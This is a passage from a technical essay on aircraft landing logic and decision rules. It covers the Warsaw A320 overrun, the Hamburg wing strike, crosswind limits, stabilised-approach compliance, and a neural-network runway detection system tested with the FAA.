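The margin also depended on how much extra speed the pilots' manual allowed for wind shear. Leyman estimated that the braking logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed 15 extra knots, leaving a margin of 8. Lufthansa's allowed 20, leaving only 3, which Leyman considered too little for gusty conditions. An airline could therefore weaken a domain assumption behind the braking software by changing its advice on wind shear.

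Pilots would have had trouble spotting the problem from the manual, which described the spoilers as extending "At MLG [main landing gear] touch down", with no explanation of how the computer detected touchdown. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, rewrote the manual's braking rules in a formal notation and found them ambiguous in several places. He recommended giving every condition in the outside world a second variable for its sensed value, so that "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown" could differ, as they did for nine seconds at Warsaw. Specialists also described the rule inconsistently. In Leyman's version, one main wheel on the ground with enough wheel speed is sufficient, whereas the version in the official report requires that wheel speed on both sides.

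### How much of the overrun came from the logic

The aircraft would probably have stopped in time if the braking devices had worked at once, or if it had arrived more slowly. Leyman modelled the landing to compare such changes. In the landing as flown, the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop (one column of his table has 3,610, apparently a misprint), but the runway was 2,800 metres long.

| Single change | Distance needed to stop | Saving |
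|---|---|---|
| Airspeed at 50 feet reduced to 20 knots above normal | 2,700 m | 460 m |
| No delay to spoilers and brakes, using a rule of one main leg plus the nose leg | 2,745 m | 415 m |
| No aquaplaning, with the braking delay unchanged | 2,910 m | 250 m |
| Tailwind reduced to the 10-knot limit | 2,955 m | 205 m |
| No long float before touchdown | 3,035 m | 125 m |
| Correct height on the approach | 3,055 m | 105 m |
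| Manual braking | 3,145 m | 15 m |

Only the first two changes would each have been enough to keep the aircraft on the runway, the first with about 100 metres to spare and the second with 55. Leyman's text gives a better figure of 2,510 metres for the changed logic, but in his table that distance also assumes no aquaplaning.

The causes affected each other, so the savings can't be read as shares of the blame. Leyman calculated what would have happened if the crew had kept to Lufthansa's limits for both extra speed and tailwind. The lower ground speed alone would have cut the distance to 2,690 metres. But a slower aircraft would also have landed with its wings level and pressed both legs down at once, so the existing logic would have let the brakes work without the delay, and the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 metres. On a runway where the tyres gripped, the wheels would have spun up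 and triggered the spoilers, and he put the distance in that case at about 2,350 metres.

Leyman had to estimate some of the aerodynamic values from experience. His model put the aircraft 2,828 metres along the runway when it had slowed to 70 knots, and the actual figure was about 2,830. That agreement is better evidence for the total than for each separate saving, because errors in two of the savings could cancel out. He also acknowledged his previous connections with Airbus. He concluded that the crew's decisions, the aircraft's design and the state of the airfield were all potential causes, and that it was not worthwhile to isolate one. At one point he suggested that speed was the stronger candidate, because the aircraft was already too fast when the braking sequence began. This is less convincing, because designers have to allow for the speeds at which crews will sometimes arrive.

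Leyman and the Polish investigators also disagreed about how slippery the runway had been, even though they had a full set of flight data. The investigators thought that aquaplaning had fully developed only near the end of the runway, where the aircraft's deceleration fell by about 30%. Leyman argued that it had lasted for the whole landing roll. He put the friction coefficient at about 0.1 throughout, far below what he would expect on an ordinary wet runway. He attributed the fall in deceleration to the aircraft turning, since the recorder measured deceleration along the fuselage, which no longer pointed the way the aircraft was sliding.

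### Causes missing from the official findings

The Polish investigators attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions after the wind shear warning. They added that the braking logic had limited what the crew could do and that the manual was inadequate. The manual recommended extra speed in wind shear but did not explain how to calculate the longer landing distance this required, even though it gave corrections for smaller effects such as icing. The investigators also found that the crew could still have gone around after approaching too fast and touching down too far along the runway.

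Höhl and Ladkin (1997) checked these findings with Why-Because Analysis. The analyst begins with the harm and asks of each earlier event whether the harm would still have happened without it, if everything else had stayed as similar as possible. If not, the event counts as a necessary cause. Repeating the question for each cause produces a graph that leads back to factors with no further causes in the account.

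Two of those original factors, the earth bank and the condition of the runway surface, were missing from the official list of causes, even though the report mentioned them. Both were the responsibility of the Polish authorities, who had also produced the report. Höhl and Ladkin noted this, and that they had seen something similar in another investigation, but drew no conclusion about motive. They did object that the investigators did not treat the bank as a cause and so did not consider recommending that the airport move it.

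The criticism of the bank is persuasive. The aircraft was still travelling at about 60 knots when it hit the bank, but on open ground it might have stopped with little damage. In a later textbook chapter, *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, Ladkin attributes most of the damage and injury to that collision. The criticism of the runway surface is less certain. Leyman's figures show that aquaplaning mattered a great deal, but three of the four main tyres were badly worn, and neither analysis separates the effects of the tyres and the surface.

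Why-Because Analysis finds necessary causes but does not rank them. Moving the bank, resurfacing the runway, changing the software and training crews differently would each have helped, at very different costs, and somebody still has to choose between them.

### Hamburg, 1 March 2008

Another Lufthansa A320 was landing at Hamburg during a winter storm, with 132 passengers on board. Shortly before touchdown, the tower reported a wind of 33 knots, gusting to 47, blowing almost directly across the runway. The 24-year-old co-pilot was flying. She had never landed an A320 in such a strong crosswind, according to *A320, Hamburg Germany, 2008*, a summary of the investigation from the safety database SKYbrary.

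The approach was stable until about eight seconds before touchdown. At 75 feet the aircraft began to drift left, away from the wind. The co-pilot steered right to correct the drift, then used left rudder to straighten the nose. As the aviation news service FlightGlobal reconstructed it, the aircraft banked 4 degrees to the left and its left main wheels briefly touched the runway. It lifted off again and rolled to 23 degrees. Both pilots pushed their sidesticks fully to the right, but the left wingtip struck the ground. The crew went around and landed safely on another runway, and nobody was injured.

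When the left wheels touched, the computers had switched the aircraft's roll controls from "flight mode" to "ground mode", in which the sidesticks could move the ailerons only about half as far. Contact by one main landing gear leg was enough to trigger the change. It took effect even though the aircraft was back in the air and the pilots needed full aileron movement. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found that this limit had contributed to the wing strike, FlightGlobal reported.

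Airbus said it limited the controls at touchdown to avoid pilot-induced oscillation. Close to the ground, a pilot can overcorrect a roll, then overcorrect the other way, making each swing larger than the last. The BFU considered the explanation understandable but still regarded the mode change as a safety problem.

Neither the pilots nor the airline's training department knew about the change. According to the operating manual, the mode would not change "until the wheels are on the ground", so that there was "no discontinuity" in the controls. Like the description of the spoilers at Warsaw, this is ambiguous, because "the wheels" could mean one pair or all of them. Pilots learn from long practice how quickly the aircraft rolls when they move the stick, and that experience misleads them if the computers halve the response without warning.

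The software was one of several factors. Reuss, the BFU's deputy director, describes its investigation in *Airbus A320 wingstrike at Hamburg Airport going around the world within hours*. The investigators thought going around would have been reasonable in such gusts. They found that the manuals contradicted each other on how to land in a crosswind, and that pilots disagreed about what the published crosswind figure meant. The best description of a technique for those conditions was in an Airbus briefing note outside the official manuals. The BFU could not say whether the crew would have gone around earlier if they had known about ground mode, but thought the knowledge would probably have influenced them.

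### Why one threshold could not fix both

At Warsaw, the computers treated an aircraft on the runway as still flying, and at Hamburg they treated a flying aircraft as having landed. Applying each rule to both landings shows why it is hard to write a rule for when an aircraft is on the ground.

| Rule for switching to "ground" | Warsaw, after the right wheels touched | Hamburg, after the bounce |
|---|---|---|
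| One main leg has been compressed | Ground (correct) | Ground (wrong) |
| Both main legs have been compressed | Air for nine seconds (wrong) | Air (correct) |

The designers had given the spoilers a strict two-leg rule and the roll controls a lenient one-leg rule. Swapping the rules would have created different dangers. If the spoilers had used the one-leg rule, a bounce like the one at Hamburg could have opened them fully while the aircraft was banked a few feet above the runway. If the roll controls had used the two-leg rule, an aircraft landing as at Warsaw would have kept its full aileron movement for nine seconds on the ground, risking the oscillation that Airbus wanted to avoid.

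Changing the load needed to compress a leg has the same problem. With a lower load, the computer would detect a light touchdown sooner, but it would also register more bounces as landings. Designers could instead make the computer wait to check that contact lasts, but at 170 knots each second of waiting uses up 87 metres of runway.

In calm weather, either rule works, because both legs compress soon after touchdown and the aircraft stays down. The Warsaw aircraft had completed 6,721 flights before the accident. In strong winds, the signals may not match whether the aircraft is on the ground, because pilots carry extra speed and land on one wheel, and gusts can lift an aircraft that has just touched down. Thousands of successful landings in ordinary weather are therefore weak evidence that signals like these will be reliable in a storm.

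Engineers could not have solved the problem by asking the pilots either, because the pilots themselves misjudged ground contact. The Warsaw crew thought that both main legs were on the runway when only one was carrying weight, and at Hamburg neither pilot realised that the aircraft had touched down.

A different combination of signals can do better than a different threshold. Leyman's example was the rule on the larger Airbus A330 and A340, which accepted one main leg and the nose leg together as proof of landing. At Warsaw the nose wheel was down after three seconds, so this rule would have allowed braking six seconds earlier. It would probably also have kept the Hamburg aircraft in flight mode, since accounts of the bounce mention only the left main leg touching. But it would still fail in some landings, for example if a pilot held the nose up for a long time on a short, wet runway.

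### What changed after each accident

Leyman heard informally that Lufthansa's first remedy after Warsaw was to recommend less than full flap in extreme weather. Flaps add lift at low speed, and at full extension they had helped to keep the weight off the wheels. Airbus then developed a change to the spoilers called phased lift dumping. *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), a directive from the French aviation authority, the DGAC, required airlines to activate it within 12 months on A320s and A321s that did not already have it. The directive does not mention Warsaw, but its stated purpose was to reduce braking delays in strong crosswinds and on runways covered by water, snow or ice.

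With phased lift dumping, the spoilers open by 10 degrees when one main leg is compressed and the crew have selected reverse thrust. This removes some of the lift, so more weight settles on the wheels and the second leg compresses. The spoilers can then open fully under the original strict rule, which the designers kept. A mistaken signal would do less harm because, as Leyman noted, the partial reduction in lift leaves enough performance for the crew to abandon the landing.

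After the change, the braking logic still relied on proxies. The computer opened the spoilers only if the position of the thrust levers also indicated that the crew intended to stop. If a pilot left one lever above idle by mistake, the spoilers might stay closed, and the automatic brakes, which depended on the spoilers opening, would not operate either. EASA's *Airbus A318/A319/A320/A321 Standard Operating Procedures* (2008) reported that this had contributed to a number of overruns. In response, Airbus added immediate crew actions to its manual and later modified the logic to cope with a misplaced lever.

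The BFU made twelve safety recommendations after Hamburg. It asked Airbus to correct the description of ground mode and to make its crosswind instructions consistent, and Airbus revised the landing techniques. It also asked EASA to commission research into measuring gusts near the runway and reporting them to pilots. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR carried out that study, which appeared in 2011.

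The BFU recommended changing the software so that the roll controls would enter ground mode "only if the aircraft is indeed on the ground", without impairing other functions. In Jackson and Zave's terms this is a requirement, and Airbus still had to choose which signals would indicate that the aircraft was on the ground. The company changed the conditions for entering ground mode, and regulators certified the new software in 2012, four years after the wing strike. Reuss says that airlines could get the new version through a service bulletin but does not describe the new conditions.

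## Deciding whether to land: crosswind limits and go-around rules

The Hamburg crew continued their approach in gusts stronger than the crosswind figure in their manual, which the captain did not regard as a limit. *Strong Gusty Crosswinds* (Rosenkrans, 2013) reports that the BFU surveyed 81 pilots from five airlines and found them about evenly divided over whether the figure was a limit or a guide. Airlines also give pilots stabilised-approach criteria, which set out numerically how steady an approach must be for the crew to continue it. Pilots disagree about what the crosswind figure means and usually land when the stabilised-approach criteria require a go-around, even though both look like the explicit requirements that a designer of an automatic system would want.

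### How a manufacturer demonstrates a crosswind

Section 25.237 of the United States regulations requires a manufacturer to establish a crosswind that it has shown to be safe for take-off and landing on a dry runway. This crosswind must be at least 20 knots or a fifth of the aircraft's stalling speed in its landing configuration, whichever is greater, but need not exceed 25 knots. For an airliner that stalls at 110 knots, the minimum would be 22 knots. European rules are the same.

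*Crosswind Certification* (van Es, 2006), by a safety researcher at the Dutch laboratory NLR, describes how manufacturers met this rule. The FAA's guide to flight testing asked for three take-offs and three landings. The test pilot judged whether the aircraft was controllable without exceptional skill or strength, and a pilot from the certifying authority flew along and made the final decision. By the formula used earlier for automatic landings, three successes rule out only failure rates above about 63%, so the evidence comes mainly from the test pilots' sense of how much control they had left.

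If the test pilots think the aircraft could have coped with more wind, the manufacturer publishes the result as a "maximum demonstrated crosswind" rather than a limit. The flight manual for the Boeing 737-400 gives 35 knots, which the company does not consider limiting on a dry runway with all engines working. Van Es found that test pilots had stopped short of the limit on practically every airliner certified in the previous forty years. The Fokker 70 was a rare exception, because it needed so much aileron when the pilot straightened it before touchdown.

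The demonstrated figure also depends on the weather during the tests. A manufacturer picks a place and a week that are likely to be windy, and if the wind turns out too light, there is usually no time to try again before certification. The figure depends on how the wind is measured, too. One manufacturer asked the tower for the mean wind as the aircraft neared the ground. Van Es estimated that another company's method, which used the aircraft's own navigation data, would have given one of the first manufacturer's aircraft a figure at least 10 knots higher. Two aircraft with different published figures may therefore handle a crosswind equally well.

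### How airlines turn the figure into a limit

Most of the airlines van Es surveyed kept their limits at or below the demonstrated value. All of them reduced the limit for wet or contaminated runways, and most reduced it for less experienced pilots. Some airlines set limits above the demonstrated value, which is legal if the manufacturer has not declared a hard limit. Boeing had published guidelines that allowed this, based on engineering judgement and pilots' simulator trials, not flight tests. The guidelines assumed a steady wind because gusts were hard to simulate, so each airline had to decide how much gust to accept.

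For the study that followed the Hamburg wing strike, NLR surveyed 115 airlines, and 36 replied. Rosenkrans reports that 83% of those that replied treated their crosswind values as hard limits. A third did not include gusts in those values, and a few let the captain decide whether to include them. Some airlines encouraged pilots to use the wind calculated by the aircraft's flight management computer, while others banned it after nearly losing an aircraft. The percentages are rough because so few airlines replied, but the replies do show that airlines gave pilots contradictory instructions.

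EASA responded with a safety bulletin, *Aeroplane Operations in Crosswind Conditions* (2014), which acknowledges that many pilots do not clearly understand where the demonstrated figure comes from. EASA encourages manufacturers to state whether the figure includes gusts, and asks airlines to consider publishing limits based on that figure and to think carefully about including gusts. None of this is mandatory. Van Es told Rosenkrans that changing the regulations was probably "a step too far" for EASA.

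A firm limit would not always have been enough. In June 1999 an American Airlines MD-82 ran off the end of a wet runway at Little Rock, Arkansas, during a thunderstorm, killing the captain and ten passengers. On the approach, the captain thought the airline's crosswind limit for a wet runway was 20 knots and the first officer thought it was 25. The first officer took out the manual to check, but the captain signalled to him to put it away. The limit for a wet runway in such poor visibility was 10 knots. A computer could easily have looked that up if it had been told that the runway was wet and which wind to compare with the limit.

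### One wind report and four answers

The crosswind component is the wind speed multiplied by the sine of the angle between the wind and the runway. Suppose an aircraft is landing due west (270 degrees) and the tower reports a wind from 330 degrees, which is 60 degrees off the runway, at 30 knots, gusting to 43.

steady crosswind = 30 × sin 60° ≈ 26 knots

crosswind in the gust = 43 × sin 60° ≈ 37 knots

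NLR recommends a more cautious calculation. Because gusts can change direction, it treats the extra wind in the gust as blowing straight across the runway, which gives a crosswind of 26 + (43 − 30) = 39 knots. Rosenkrans notes that this method was compulsory in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s.

An airline could compare this report with the A320's demonstrated 33 knots, gusting to 38, in at least four ways.

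| What the airline compares | Crosswind | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wind with the steady figure, ignoring gusts | 26 knots | 33 knots | Inside |
| Gust with the steady figure | 37 knots | 33 knots | Outside |
| Gust with the gust figure | 37 knots | 38 knots | Inside |
| Gust, treated as fully across the runway, with the gust figure | 39 knots | 38 knots | Outside |

Pilots split in much the same way when the BFU gave them a similar problem about landing an aircraft with the A320's figures in a wind gusting to 40 knots. In results quoted by decurion (2011) in a pilots' forum post, *Crosswind Certification*, 40% said they could land if they did not consider the gusts operationally relevant, while 36% said the gusts put the landing outside the aircraft's limits.

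The tower's report summarises the wind, giving the average over the last two minutes and the strongest gust of the last ten. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation (2000), a peak of 25 knots is reported as 15 knots gusting to 25. If the peak came within the last two minutes, it also raises the average, and the report may read 20 gusting to 25, or just 20. A crew who ignore gusts would then compare their limit with 20 knots instead of 15. In the United States, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found that controllers and pilots at several locations had complained for more than a decade about inconsistent and unreliable wind information.

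Van Es described incidents in which a pilot asked the tower for the current wind every ten seconds, heard values that varied widely, and landed as soon as one fell below the company limit. At least one of these aircraft went off the runway. The pilot had technically obeyed the limit, and a badly specified automatic system could do the same by acting on the first acceptable reading.

A designer could remove the ambiguity by choosing the most cautious of the four readings and requiring the wind to stay within the limit for some minutes. But more than half of the crosswind accidents and incidents that NLR examined happened in less wind than the manufacturer had demonstrated. In many of them the pilot had used the wrong technique. The designer therefore needs to combine the crosswind figure with some check on how the approach is going.

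### The stabilised-approach rule

The Flight Safety Foundation published a widely used version of that check in 2000. It sets a height, known as a gate, by which the approach must be stable. The gate is 1,000 feet above the airport when the crew are flying in cloud or poor visibility and 500 feet when they can see well. At the gate and below it, the aircraft must meet all of these conditions:

- It is on the correct path, within one dot (a division on the cockpit display) of both ILS beams, and needs only small changes in heading and pitch to stay there.
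- Its speed is between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it.
- It is descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute, unless the crew have briefed for a steeper approach.
- The landing gear and flaps are set for landing, and the engine power is appropriate.
- The crew have finished their briefings and checklists.

If the aircraft fails any of the stabilized approach criteria once it is below the gate, the crew must go around immediately. The aircraft at Warsaw in 1993 was about 29 knots above its normal approach speed at 50 feet, so a crew following this rule would not have landed it.

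Most of the rule would be easy to program, except for the words "small" and "appropriate", which matter most in gusts, when a pilot or an autopilot has to keep making corrections. A later draft allows "momentary overshoots" caused by the atmosphere but not "frequent or sustained" ones, so someone still has to decide how many are frequent.

### How often crews comply

Crews rarely obey the rule. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) cites earlier studies in which 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable, and crews went on to land from 95% to 97% of those. Airlines that tracked their own crews privately told the project that between 3% and 5% of unstable approaches ended in a go-around. A couple of airlines put the figure close to 100%, so near-full compliance is at least possible.

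To find out why crews continue, the Foundation commissioned the consultancy Presage Group to survey pilots online. The 2,340 who completed the survey had a median of 10,000 flying hours. Each described either their last unstable approach that ended in a landing or their last go-around. If a pilot had recently experienced both, the researchers chose at random which one to ask about. This prevents differences between types of pilot from explaining the results, but it does not remove the effects of hindsight. The events were about three years old on average, and pilots who had gone around had a reason to remember the situation as dangerous.

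Among the randomly assigned pilots, those who had landed rated their own experience as the strongest influence on the decision, followed by the competence of the crew. They rated company pressure to land very low and pressure from colleagues somewhat higher. They were just as confident in their ability to fly a go-around as the pilots who had gone around, so fear of the manoeuvre does not explain their choice. The two groups differed most in how risky or unmanageable they thought the instability was. On a six-point scale, those who had landed gave it an average of 2.4, compared with 4.2 for those who had gone around. Those who had landed also tended to think their company's criteria were unrealistic.

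### Evidence that the pilots see more than the rule

The survey contains some evidence that pilots chose sensibly. Of the approaches they continued, 85% were in good visibility, compared with 73% of those they abandoned. The continued approaches also less often involved wind shear (13% against 20%) or a slippery or contaminated runway (6% against 12%). The rule treats a small deviation the same whether the runway below is long and dry or short and icy, while a pilot can tell these situations apart. Pilots also reported that most of the landings from these continued approaches were uneventful.

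Going around has dangers of its own. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. Airlines operate nearly 40 million flights a year. If 4% of approaches are unstable and crews go around from 3% of those, going around from all of them would add about 1.5 million go-arounds a year. Blajev and Curtis suggest that going around could prevent about half of all accidents, but their calculation does not subtract the accidents that extra go-arounds would cause.

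The gate also misses many of the landings that go wrong. In the Foundation's data, 52% of the aircraft that ran off a runway while landing had flown a stable approach and became unstable only in the last moments. Many airlines seem to doubt that every breach matters. They tell pilots to go around if an approach breaks any one of the criteria, but set their flight-data systems to alert managers only when it breaks more than one.

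### Evidence that success has taught them to accept risk

Speed made much less difference to pilots' decisions. The aircraft was more than 20 knots too fast in 63% of the approaches they continued and 58% of those they abandoned, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is a serious oversight because excess speed at Warsaw lengthened the landing and delayed the brakes.

The pilots who landed also agreed more strongly that they should have decided differently, averaging about 4.2 out of 6, compared with 1.4 for those who had gone around. Fewer than half of the pilots who landed had discussed a go-around at the time. Blajev and Curtis interpret the pattern as "normalization of deviance", a phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It describes how an organisation comes to treat a breach of its own rules as normal because nothing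 bad has followed.

Unstable approaches rarely lead to accidents. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, a report from the airlines' trade association, IATA, puts the share of approach and landing accidents to which an unstable approach contributed at 26% between 2016 and 2020. Approach and landing accidents make up about 65% of all accidents, and the overall rate for 2021 to 2025 was 1.27 per million flights. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.21 accidents involving an unstable approach per million flights. A million flights include about 40,000 unstable approaches, so roughly one in 190,000 unstable approaches contributes to an accident.

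A pilot who makes 200 landings a year would have about eight unstable approaches a year, or 240 in a thirty-year career. Even if pilots continued every one, fewer than one in 700 would ever have an accident on an unstable approach, and the rest would conclude from experience that their judgement was sound. Yet by the same figures, an unstable approach is about eight times as likely as a stable one to end in an accident. The estimate combines data from different periods, and bad weather probably accounts for some of the difference, since it can cause both instability and accidents.

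Managers could see the risk better because they have data from thousands of flights, but few seem to look at it. The real go-around compliance rate is almost certainly below 10%, but only 14 of the 128 airline managers in a companion survey reported a rate that low.

Experts can also make matters worse by improvising. An Aer Lingus captain at Dublin abandoned an approach because the A320 was too high, then manually flew a circle to lose height instead of flying a standard go-around. Travel Extra's *Task-saturation* reports that the aircraft banked to 44 degrees, twice flew too slowly and climbed 700 feet above its cleared altitude before the crew recovered and landed safely. The airline has since banned such circles during approaches with passengers on board.

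Neither explanation covers all the evidence. Pilots seem to respond to runway and weather conditions that the rule ignores, but they have no reliable way to learn how much extra risk they are accepting. To test whether they choose well, researchers would have to compare the measured risk of continued approaches with that of abandoned ones, and Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that their survey did not measure this.

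### Moving the gates

Blajev and Curtis proposed a rule closer to what pilots consider reasonable. Pilots in the survey thought they should be on the right path by about 800 feet but could still correct their speed and descent rate at about 500. The proposed rule therefore has three gates, which are the same in cloud and clear weather.

| Height | 2000 rule | 2017 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Stable, or go around, in cloud or poor visibility | Landing gear and flaps set |
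| 500 feet | Stable, or go around, in good visibility | Fully stable, but crew may continue if they can be stable by the next gate |
| 300 feet | No separate gate, except for wings level after a circling approach | Stable, or go around without hesitation |

Although the proposal is more lenient in some ways, it cuts the permitted excess speed from 20 knots to 10, before any allowance for wind. It also requires the monitoring pilot to call out the aircraft's state at every gate, even when there is no problem, so that nobody mistakes silence for approval.

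The justification for 300 feet uses a deliberately bad case, in which an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, about twice the normal rate, with its engines idling. Certification rules allow the engines eight seconds to deliver enough power to climb. In that time the aircraft would lose 1,500 ÷ 60 × 8 = 200 feet, leaving 100 feet to spare. The calculation is conservative because the descent would slow as the power increased, but it does not cover a sudden loss of wind at the same moment.

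The Foundation wanted airlines to try the new gates before it adopted them. It also urged airlines to install systems that automatically warn of an unstable approach, and thought these might be the most effective remedy. Honeywell's system begins its warnings at 450 feet and gives a final "Unstable, Unstable" at 300. Installing it puts part of the landing decision into software, although the pilot can still ignore the warning.

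Recent accident figures are broadly encouraging, but they do not measure go-around compliance. IATA (2026) counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024 but slightly above the five-year average. Fatal accidents fell from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes that tail strikes, landing-gear events and runway excursions were still among the most common accident types in 2025. According to AVweb's *NBAA*, a business aviation trade association reviewed 40 accidents and incidents from the first quarter of 2026 and called for "strict adherence" to the stabilised-approach criteria, though investigators had not yet established the causes of many of them.

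### What a designer would have to choose

If an aircraft is 22 knots too fast at 500 feet, in good visibility and approaching a long, dry runway, a system built to the 2000 rule would go around. The 2017 proposal would give the aircraft another 200 feet of descent to slow down. An airliner on a normal descent path loses 10 to 20 knots per nautical mile, so it would lose 7 to 13 knots in that distance, and it needs to lose 12. The system could calculate whether the aircraft was likely to slow down enough, which a busy pilot can only estimate. A system built to copy current practice would almost certainly land.

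A designer who copied practice would also have to decide whose to copy. In a separate survey at six North American airlines, 2,035 pilots gave the lowest height at which they thought a go-around would be safe in various conditions. For an unstable approach with a crosswind just above 30 knots, 21% chose 1,000 feet, 37% chose 500 feet, and 16% chose the start of the runway or later. Averaging these answers would give a height that few of the pilots chose.

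The written rule is easier to defend to a certifier, and a machine would follow it every time. That could cause many go-arounds, some riskier than the landings they replaced, unless the machine also flew steadier approaches than pilots do. Some causes of instability are outside the machine's control. More than a third of the pilots who recalled continuing an unstable approach reported a late clearance or poor directions from air traffic control.

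A designer could instead write the exceptions into the rule. Blajev and Curtis give the example of an airline that requires a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway, the crew could agree in advance to extend the limit to ten seconds if the runway was longer than they needed by a set percentage. An automatic system could apply the same exception once the airline and the regulator had agreed on the percentage.

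## Recognising the runway with a neural network

A crew approaching through cloud may fly on instruments down to the decision height, typically 200 feet above the runway. Unless they are using automatic landing or other special equipment for fog, they need a visual reference to go lower and must go around without one, even if the approach is stable. United States rules, set out in eCFR's *§ 91.175 Takeoff and landing under IFR*, list ten references, including the approach lights, the runway markings and the threshold, where the landing surface begins. At least one must be "distinctly visible and identifiable to the pilot". The European rules quoted in *Visual References* use the same phrase.

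Parts of the rule are precise. A pilot who can see only the approach lights may descend to 100 feet, but no lower without also seeing the red bars near the runway end of those lights. This matters in bad weather because, according to the American pilots' association AOPA, the brightest approach lights may be all a pilot can see through fog, heavy rain or snow. But the rule sets no brightness or contrast at which a light becomes "distinctly visible", so the pilot decides whether it is.

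The phrase refers to a person, as "exceptional piloting skill" does in the landing-distance rule. But visibility is easier to study than skill, because engineers can show a person and a machine the same picture and compare their answers.

### Writing down where the network must work

To find the runway with a camera instead of radio beams, a programmer might tell the computer to look for two long edges that converge towards the horizon, with white stripes at the near end. That description also fits some roads, and it fails if trees hide part of the runway. Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* calls such handcrafted methods too brittle for unconstrained surroundings and explains why the company chose a neural network for its test airliner.

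A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called parameters. Engineers collect labelled pictures, and a training program repeatedly alters the parameters to reduce the network's errors on those pictures. Somebody still has to state where the network must work and how accurate it must be.

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail a system for small aircraft that the Swiss company Daedalean worked on with the FAA for a year. The system gives guidance between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, so its specification stops about 1,800 feet short of the threshold and excludes the flare.

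The system's operating conditions are daylight, with the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon, and visibility of at least 4 kilometres. The runway needs a hard surface and clearly visible markings, which rules out snow cover. A pilot with a 200-foot decision height can typically land in visibility of half a mile, or about 800 metres. The system's operating conditions therefore exclude the weather in which the visual-reference rule matters most.

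Balduzzi and colleagues define visibility as the distance at which a human observer can make out a large object such as a runway, so their specification still depends on a person's eyesight. But a computer can check the requirements they wrote for the network itself. The network must find runways in pictures with a brightness between 30 and 140, a contrast between 25 and 95 and a sharpness above 4.5.

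These numbers are proxies that describe the whole picture, so a dark wood beside a white field could produce high contrast even if snow hid the runway.

### From a picture to a position

The camera takes six pictures a second. One network finds the runway in each picture, and a second network receives a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around it. The second network outputs six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angles of its lines and the position of the point where its edges would meet if extended. Ordinary software then uses these to calculate the six numbers that give the aircraft's position and orientation, and smooths the results over time.

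The calculation of height shows how this works. For a level camera above the runway's extended centreline,

h = w / (2 tan(θ/2))

where h is the height, w is the runway's width and θ is the angle between its edges in the picture. Seen from 60 metres up, the edges of a runway 32 metres wide make an angle of about 30 degrees. If the network overestimates that angle by one degree, the calculated height falls by about 2 metres.

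A single camera cannot distinguish a small runway nearby from a large one further away, so the system has to take the runway's width from a database, and the accuracy of that entry is a domain assumption. If the database listed the 32-metre runway as 30 metres wide, the system would place the aircraft about 6% too low and too close, even if the network made no error in processing the image. An error of this kind occurred in one of Daedalean's test flights.

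### Two hundred thousand pictures

For a learned component, the requirements must also cover the data, because the training images determine much of the behaviour that written rules would specify in ordinary software. Daedalean's staff labelled over 200,000 real images from 14 airports, taking about 20 seconds each, or roughly 1,100 hours in all. The team added 30,000 computer-generated images and produced many more variants by cropping, rotating and brightening the originals.

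The total overstates how varied the network's training images were. Three flights in Florida supplied about 20,000 of them, but these came from only about 40 approaches, and each picture was almost identical to the one taken a sixth of a second earlier. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of positions in the specification into 1,000 boxes and found images in about 700 of them. The empty boxes mostly represented dangerous positions in which nobody wanted to fly, such as close to the runway but pointing well away from it. The team also concluded that it needed more pictures taken in poor weather.

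The labels also depend on human judgement, because annotators decide where the runway's edges are. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a network may learn any mistake annotators make consistently. Annotators can't label a runway they can't find in fog, although an accurate record of the aircraft's position could be used to work out where it is.

The team held back several sets of about 2,000 images to test the network on unfamiliar scenes. The errors below are in the distance, in pixels, used to locate the runway threshold in the image. They were measured partway through training, before any smoothing.

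| Held-back images | Median error | 95% of errors are below | Errors within the network's own stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection from the training flights | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Separate approaches in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Separate approaches at Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

On new runways, the median error was about ten times as large as on the random selection. More worryingly, the network was far too confident. It estimates its margin of error as one standard deviation, which should cover about 68% of errors, but on new runways it covered only 27% (last column). The system was still being designed, so the team did not collect a final test set, which developers must not see until training is complete. These figures therefore show where the design was weak and do not measure a finished product.

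### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021 the team demonstrated the system to FAA staff in a Cessna 182. A pilot flew the aircraft throughout.

| Approaches | Light | Approaches to this runway in the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Clear day | 25 | Good guidance, with brief interruptions when the pilot manoeuvred sharply |
| 4 | Clear day | None | Good guidance in two, none in the other two |
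| 3 | Low sun and severe glare | None | Good guidance, apart from a small error in distance and height |
| 7 | Fading light, continuing after sunset | 2 | Useful guidance that began later as it grew darker |

In the two approaches without guidance, the system also detected a parallel runway and could not determine which runway was the right one. It correctly reported that its estimates were too uncertain to use. While flying between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. The small error in the glare came from an incorrect runway width in the database.

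Each flight ended with another landing at the home airport. The first, on a clear day, went well. The second was in low light, and the system did not find the runway, although the FAA pilots could see it. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than the pilots' view.

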